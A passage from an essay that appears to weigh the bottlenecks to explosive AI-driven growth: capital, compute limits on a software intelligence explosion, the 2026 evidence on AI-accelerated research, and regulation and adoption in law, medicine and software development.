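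Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth from an investment rate of about a fifth because their model lets cheap AI workers make up for scarce machines. If investment in the model were split between AI workers and machines to maximise growth, each AI worker would have only about $6,400 of other capital, compared with about $424,000 of capital for each American worker. That might be enough for an AI that does accounting but not for one that runs a steelworks. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and capital. Most estimates are lower, so workers with so few machines would probably produce much less than the model predicts.

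Physical capital could become more productive in other ways. Robots could run a factory day and night, which might nearly double its output without a second building. An economy of machines would also need fewer houses and offices, which make up much of today's capital. If each unit of output needed a third as much capital as it does now, investing a fifth of output could support growth of about 20 to 24% a year, before any gains from new ideas. Growth of 30% would then require investing 25 to 30% of output, a rate that several Asian economies have exceeded for decades.

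## Experiments and computing power in research

New ideas could make output grow faster than energy and capital alone allow, but only if AI speeds up research. Economists have worked out the bottleneck argument most precisely for research on AI itself. Progress in AI requires experiments, which need computing power. If a company had unlimited AI researchers but no new chips, the researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for results. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last, and progress would eventually slow.

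Davidson puts numbers on this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The calculation uses the standard production function, with the pace of software progress as output. The inputs are research labour and computing power, and each takes half of the spending. If computing power stays fixed, research can become at most 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup> times as fast. The middle column applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in research labour:

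| σ | Pace with 1,000 times as much research labour | Greatest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, which limits research to about six times today's pace. With the σ of 0.3 that Gechert and colleagues found for capital and labour, research could speed up by only 35%.

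The assumption that spending is split equally matters more than Davidson suggests. If computing took three-quarters of research spending, which is plausible at companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on it, the limit at a σ of 0.83 would fall from 32 to about 4.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in factories. Factory estimates describe what happens when firms hire more workers, but AI systems doing research could also become smarter and think faster. The median guess among eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, better researchers alone could reach the limit that the manufacturing estimate implies.

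AI researchers could also get more from each chip by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. For these reasons Davidson finds a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, but accepts that a sceptic could defend one. There may also be several routes to better AI, in which case only one has to work without heavy computing.

The best objection is that an AI experiment is itself a computation, so it needs less computing power as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Neither input is fixed in that case, so the ceiling no longer applies.

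Sceptics can reply that researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, perhaps those that use 1% of a company's computing power. More efficient software doesn't increase the number of experiments of that size. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow. This may be partly because the field hired many more researchers, but that would suggest researchers can partly make up for having fewer experiments.

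Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and tentatively gives a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 40% chance. To meet the definition, software improvements made within a year, without more hardware, would have to match the gain from a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

How much faster research would have to become depends on its current pace. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. At tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold gain is five years of progress, so achieving it in one year would require an average pace five times today's. At threefold a year, the same gain is more than ten years of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold the gain is less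 than three years of progress. A limit of six times today's pace could therefore permit or prevent an explosion, depending on which estimate is right, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### Computing power or near-frontier experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies instead of factories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They then looked at how much computing power companies bought per employee as wages rose relative to its price:

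ln(research computing ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

They allowed each company a different constant. The estimated σ was 2.58, which would make computing and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they measured by dividing research computing by the computing used for training. To do this, they added training computing to the regression. The estimated σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research uses researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

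An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. Purchases have risen more than proportionally to the fall in price, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest training runs have also become 100 times bigger. A near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much as before, yet each researcher still runs the same number of them, so σ is zero when measured by experiments instead of computing.

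The data don't clearly favour either version. If the first were right, adding training computing should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. The second relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research.

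Their theory shows why the choice matters so much. In the model, software improves at the rate

θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F<sup>λ</sup>

where A is the quality of existing software, F is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing software affects further progress, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If σ is below one and computing is fixed, F has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ to be above one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

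But if better software reduces the computing power that experiments need, F rises in proportion to A whatever the value of σ. An explosion then requires only that φ + λ exceed one, the same condition as for substitutes. The disagreement about σ becomes a disagreement about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments that use little computing power.

Some techniques show their value only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger. A company could dismiss that method after a small test. Because of such techniques, growth in computing power has contributed to past gains in efficiency, and those gains might not continue with fixed hardware. Davidson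 expects the effect to be small because AI companies probably measure their progress over a few months, during which the size of training runs changes little. This is a guess about private data, which Davidson asks the companies to publish.

Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) gives some idea of what small runs can reveal. They combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations per model, about two million times fewer than GPT-4 used. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. That is well below Epoch AI's estimate of several-fold a year, perhaps because many gains appear only in larger runs or because companies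 keep their best methods private.

### Capability and efficiency

Davidson's calculation treats all research labour as interchangeable, so enough mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) drops that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

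An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research, as in Baumol's argument. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. Tadepalli measures the efficiency return as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return similarly measures how fast AI raises the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above one, because each doubling of cumulative research effort then more than doubles both efficiency and that ceiling.

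The efficiency estimate is a ratio of growth rates. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli measures AI capability with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Since 2023, the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. In the model, each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

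| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a return above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore happens in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust, because efficiency has the smaller return in 80% of simulations.

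Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion happens in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% to more than threefold a year, so better measurement could change the forecast a lot.

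The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is what the dispute is about. The 49% figure is how often AI researchers would be productive enough if experiments never held them back. Including experiments as another necessary input would lower that figure. The model also leaves out full automation of AI research, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient. Both of these choices could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

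### What the acceleration of 2026 shows

Company data on recent progress can also help us look for the constraint. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR that used figures for 13 models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

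This is weak evidence about whether computing power limits research, because OpenAI did not hold its computing power fixed. The faster decline could come from better ideas, more chips or both. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power to spare. If so, the data show the kind of burst that Besiroglu expects when a bottleneck is removed, and the pace may not last.

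Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two capability indices show no break like the one in the loss data. To explain the gap, METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

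The graph itself may be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the measurement, and tested the models on a small amount of text.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the question more directly, because METR tried to separate AI's help from growth in computing. It drew on internal data, much of which Anthropic did not let METR publish. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training computing did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

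If AI raised the pace of AI research by 80%, the lowest estimates of σ from factories can't apply to that research, because they limit the speed-up to 35%. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the low end of that range is compatible with almost any σ.

The acceleration may have another cause. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months, but Globaia notes that METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the study.

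### Experiments with fixed hardware

None of these studies deliberately varied how much computing power researchers had. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to get better data. An AI company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and different numbers of AI assistants, then compare their progress. If extra assistants helped a team with few chips almost as much as a team with many, computing power would not be a severe bottleneck. The company would also have to run experiments of different sizes, because results from small models might not apply to large ones.

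Public competitions already hold hardware fixed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that entrants cut the time about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They credited AI with five improvements, which contributed a fairly small share of the total, and it is unclear whether progress has accelerated.

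Each run in the competition uses little computing power, so a shortage of it probably isn't what limits AI's contribution. AI may lack good enough ideas, or people may already have found most of the easy improvements. The competition is a problem both for sceptics who treat computing power as the first limit on research and for optimists who expect a large supply of AI labour to speed up software progress whenever experiments need little computing.

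### Mathematics, software security and the laboratory

If experiments are the main bottleneck, AI should speed up fields that need few of them before fields that need many. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check some proofs line by line. In METR's comparison, new combinatorics papers on a popular research archive rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. AI also helped solve or partly solve three problems from well-known lists. For example, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials.

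The clearest acceleration in METR's data was in finding software security flaws. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI can test a suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the program, without waiting for a physical experiment. But the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, so the rise in disclosures may exaggerate how many important flaws AI found.

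These two fields fit the bottleneck claim, but optimisation does not. Programmers can test a faster chess engine or scheduling program using only a computer, yet METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI searches for security flaws, that some fields may be harder for AI, or that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Being able to run experiments easily hasn't been enough to make progress accelerate.

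Fields with quick tests are also easier to train AI on, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an answer is right. AI might therefore be better at mathematics than biology today because it has had more training in mathematics. In that case the gap could narrow as AI improves, even if biological experiments stay slow. There is little data to settle this, because most sciences have no single measure of progress. METR notes that fields with such a measure usually have results that are easy to check. A comparison based on these measures therefore mostly leaves out laboratory science.

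There is still good reason to expect laboratories to be slower, because better software reduces the computing power that AI experiments need but doesn't make cells divide faster, patients recover sooner or rocket fuel burn differently. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen without an equally large acceleration in medicine or engineering.

Benjamin Jones's calculation about income implied a σ of about 0.37. If we apply that value to research tasks, we get a rough idea of how much AI might speed up such fields. Making half of research instant would make the whole process 1.5 times as fast. Making 90% of it instant would make the process 3.9 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require making all but 2% instant. These percentages are shares of spending, and the calculation assumes that the resources for the remaining laboratory work stay fixed.

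### Parallel trials and simulation

Optimists can reply that laboratories could expand and run many more experiments at once. Suppose researchers must make four design choices, each with ten options, and every test takes a month. They can't test the options for one choice until they have settled the choice before it:

| Method | Tests | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | 40 | 40 months |
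| All ten options for one choice at once | 40 | 4 months |
| All 10,000 combinations at once | 10,000 | 1 month |

The first change saves three years without adding any tests. The second saves three more months but needs 250 times as many tests. Running trials in parallel can therefore remove a lot of waiting with few extra tests at first, but further savings can require far more. It can't shorten a single test, so a drug whose effects take five years to appear still needs a five-year trial.

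AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing them better. If it could correctly rule out nine of the ten options at each stage, researchers would need only four tests, although these would still take four months. If it could make all four choices correctly in advance, researchers would need only one month for a final check. In this example AI saves more time by predicting results than by analysing them faster.

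Simulation could do some of that predicting, but its value depends on how well researchers understand the system. Engineers can simulate the forces on many rocket parts accurately because they know the physics and have measured the materials. They still launch prototypes because parts can interact in ways the simulation leaves out. Researchers know much less about how a new drug will affect a whole patient.

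Like a better laboratory test, a simulation that rejected more bad drugs would reduce the number of human trials per success, but each successful drug would take just as long to test. That trial could be shorter only if the simulation replaced some of the evidence from patients, and if regulators trusted it enough to allow that.

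## Regulation and human adoption

A simulation can replace part of a drug trial only if regulators accept it, and they don't have to accept it just because the software improves. Such rules, and people's habits and preferences, are the hardest bottlenecks to judge because they seldom have a market price and can change with politics. Rules may also weaken as AI becomes more valuable, because voters would lose far more from a ban on an AI that could double their income than from a ban on a mildly useful one.

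### The case for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that adoption will be slow. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread much as electricity did, though its effects could still be enormous. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws eventually change to suit them. Faster invention shortens only the first of these stages, so it saves little time if the later ones take decades. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernising it is obvious.

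Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875%.

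Some habits can change quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so OpenAI removed that barrier by redesigning the product.

The barriers in medicine are harder to remove. Most American doctors use AI for something, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice lawsuits, professional codes and rules on medical devices discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Because these safeguards overlap, removing one might change nothing. Each would then seem to have a shadow price of zero even though together they limit adoption, like the bakery's oven and flour.

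People may also want a human when no rule requires one. This preference is easier to measure than a rule because it can show up in prices, as when people pay more for a concert than for a recording. But few patients have been offered an AI doctor as good as a human one, so their current preferences are weak evidence of what they would choose. If they kept paying for human doctors when equally good AI doctors were available, growth might be slower, but they would be getting what they wanted. A licensing law could slow growth just as much by denying them the choice.

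The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI might speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI cannot remove obstacles in courts or hospitals by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI does achieve such self-improvement. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. That judgement looks weaker now that METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Their point about courts and hospitals doesn't depend on that judgement, though, and one way to test the point is to look at the American legal profession.

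### Lawyers in Arizona and Utah

American states forbid people without a law licence from applying the law to someone else's situation. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how this affects people sued by debt collectors, more than 70% of whom lose because they never respond. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but it asks about legal doctrines that few people understand. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help, it needed a court order to protect the volunteers, and an appeals court threw that order out. A chatbot could explain the form in seconds, but whoever offered the chatbot might face the same legal risk.

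Three of the four diagnostic tests suggest that such rules bind:

- **Price.** Most states also restrict who can own a law firm or share its fees. In 2017, clients of small firms paid an average of $260 an hour, but the lawyers effectively earned only $25 to $40, because they spent most of their time finding clients, doing paperwork and chasing payments. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that large companies could offer the same help for $30 to $50. If so, the ownership rules cost clients more than $200 an hour. This is a rough shadow price, and it assumes that the companies would pass on their savings.
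- **Workarounds.** LegalZoom, which automates routine documents, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice in at least four states since 2011 and is still in business. Uber and Airbnb went further in their own industries. They accepted fines and grew so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they did.
- **What happens when the rule changes.** Arizona abolished its ownership restrictions, and Utah let businesses apply for exemptions from its rules. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised businesses rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona. In Utah, where the state's supreme court made it harder to qualify, the number fell from 39 to 11.

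The comparison is good evidence that the rules keep businesses out, but it doesn't show that clients in Arizona got cheaper or better help. Some businesses may also have chosen Arizona over Utah. The politics give little reason to expect rules to loosen as the benefits become clear. Lawyers and commerce groups asked the courts in both states to limit the experiments, although Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints.

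Looser licensing might not make winning a case any cheaper, because a client needs better legal work than the other side has. If both sides use AI to write longer arguments, neither gains an advantage. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, while computers were making documents much easier to produce. Repealing a licensing law would not stop this competition from lowering the value of extra legal work.

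Judges' time is another limit. The law professor Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Moving all government spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would expand their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could ease the shortage by letting both sides agree to have an AI decide their dispute. Curl and colleagues see advantages in this if both sides choose it freely, but they oppose replacing judges altogether. They say their support for human involvement is a view about what is right, not a forecast.

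### Whether rules would give way to large gains

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay AI's economic effects but doubt it would hold growth down for several decades. They expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Governments have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons, but some countries built them anyway because the military advantage was so large. Advanced AI would offer both military power and enormous wealth.

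Their historical example is England, which banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, workers left anyway, and England eventually repealed the ban. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself. It is much weaker evidence that a country can't restrict how a technology is used at home, because an AI doctor needs permission wherever its patients live, while a smuggler needs only one willing buyer abroad.

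The type of rule also matters, because some rules are easier to enforce than others. Governments could limit AI training, ban certain uses, or restrict the data that developers may use. Besiroglu objects that as training gets cheaper, enforcing limits on it would soon require mass surveillance. This is a strong objection, and Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason why training could not eventually need as little energy and data as a human brain. But the objection applies only weakly to bans on particular uses, because a regulator can stop a hospital from billing for a model's prescriptions without finding every copy of the model.

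Competition between countries makes it harder to suppress AI for long. Suppose a country with 5% of world output allows AI everywhere and grows by 30% a year, while all the others restrict it and grow by 3%. World growth would start at about 4% and reach 12% after ten years and 26% after twenty, when the permissive country would produce 85% of the world's output. Restrictions covering 95% of the world economy would delay very fast growth by about two decades but not prevent it. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that suppression would need lasting worldwide coordination. The example assumes that the country could get enough chips, energy and materials, which the others might refuse to sell.

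Even Clancy, the sceptic in the debate with Besiroglu, treats existing regulation mainly as a delay. He expects governments to update their rules eventually, but slowly, through democratic politics. Besiroglu describes a more alarming possibility. If AI made most human labour nearly worthless and helped governments suppress protests, workers would lose political power, and the people who profited from AI could shape the rules. Clancy objected that this assumes AI is already very powerful. If rules keep AI out of the most valuable work, the gains from AI may never become large enough to overcome them.

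Large gains can also strengthen a rule's defenders. If a law reserves some tasks for people while everything else becomes plentiful, those tasks could come to account for most spending. Consumers would then have a very strong reason to want the law repealed, but the licence holders would have most of the economy's income to spend on defending it. The outcome would depend on how many people held licences and how well they were organised, neither of which is included in the growth models.

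Some rules are already loosening. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial, begun in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has prescribed, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

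This is evidence of a delay, because the plan removes the need for a doctor's approval in stages. The plan is also very limited, since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah allowed this use of AI in medicine after its supreme court had tightened the rules for new legal businesses, so a state's general attitude to innovation is a poor guide to any particular rule.

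### What happens where few rules apply

Programmers need no licence, so software shows how fast adoption can be when the law places few limits on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and the data covered 196,212 of them between January 2024 and April 2026.

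The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. In their main estimate, He and colleagues find that AI made each developer 1.46 times as productive, measured by pull requests, and that the rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone. Two stricter methods gave a gain of only 14 to 18% and could not firmly rule out zero, but they probably understate a gain that grows with use.

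Besiroglu expects AI workers to need less reorganisation than earlier machines did, and ten months is far shorter than the 40 years factories took to electrify. But conditions at this company were unusually favourable, because staff had unlimited access to AI tools and managers wanted everyone to use them. Older systems also limited the gains. AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, much as electric motors helped new factories most.

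The company also got around its human bottleneck by shifting much of the checking to software when each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. A hospital could not legally have made the same switch on its own. The study is therefore evidence of a delay of less than a year where the law does not require a person to do the work.

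More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The effects of all the tools together shrank at each step towards a finished product:

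| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. With that value, the standard production function implies that unlimited help with tasks that make up half of spending would raise output by only 26%.

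This is the best evidence for a ceiling in any of the 2026 studies, but the ceiling holds only while people keep doing the later steps. The first AI tools, which only completed lines of code, raised releases by 10%, so newer tools have already tripled the gain. The count of releases may also understate progress if each release now contains more improvements. But on four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, even though developers launched more apps. Either the extra apps were poor, or customers had not found them yet, in which case the problem would be a delay.

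### Adoption and profits across the economy

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20% of American businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026. By December 2026 the share was 25%, according to a Goldman Sachs report summarised in CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026). But FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI.

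Firm size explains some of the gap, because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 workers used AI, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau also widened its question in November 2025, from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so a chart that joins the old and new figures would exaggerate the growth.

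The Census figures show a delay in adoption but no ceiling, since the share of firms using AI is still rising. Firms now seem to foresee the delay. TechInformed describes a government comparison of firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. If unforeseen obstacles were still holding firms back, adoption would probably have fallen short of their plans again. However, the comparison only covers whether firms use AI, and starting to use it is much easier than reorganising a business around it.

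Most firms don't yet use AI much. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. One would expect these results if large gains were still a long way off, but also if the gains were always going to be small.

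McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. This does not show that AI-driven growth has hit a ceiling or been delayed. A company that cuts its costs may have to lower its prices if its rivals cut their costs too, so customers would benefit while profits stayed the same. The figure also counts companies without measuring the size of their gains, so those gains could have doubled while the share stayed at 37%.

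### Whether lightly regulated industries grow faster

The remaining diagnostic test is whether industries that need little permission are ahead of others, as they should be if permission is the bottleneck. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with 25% of all firms. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) also reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily.

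Neither finding shows that regulation was the cause. Language models are unusually good at code and text, so computing and publishing would probably have adopted them early under any rules. Output per worker can also rise without output growing. The same industries have been cutting staff, and a firm that makes as much as before with 10% fewer people has raised its output per worker by 11%. A fairer test would compare the same work under different rules, such as acne treatment in Utah and in a state that still requires a doctor.

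### Output and productivity in late 2026

Building data centres adds to GDP before AI does any useful work in them, so GDP growth is a poor guide to what firms gain from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that this construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. Its effect on jobs is clearer. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres with 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI.

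Productivity is a better measure of what AI does once firms use it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread.

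These figures fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt, while Besiroglu expects explosive growth only once AI can do most of the work that people do. Neither forecast implies a visible jump in 2026. Even the highest of Narayanan's estimates, a gain of 0.875%, would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year if it arrived over three years, too little to distinguish from normal yearly variation. If AI could do most of the work of doctors and lawyers and the output of medicine and law still barely rose, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view over Besiroglu's.
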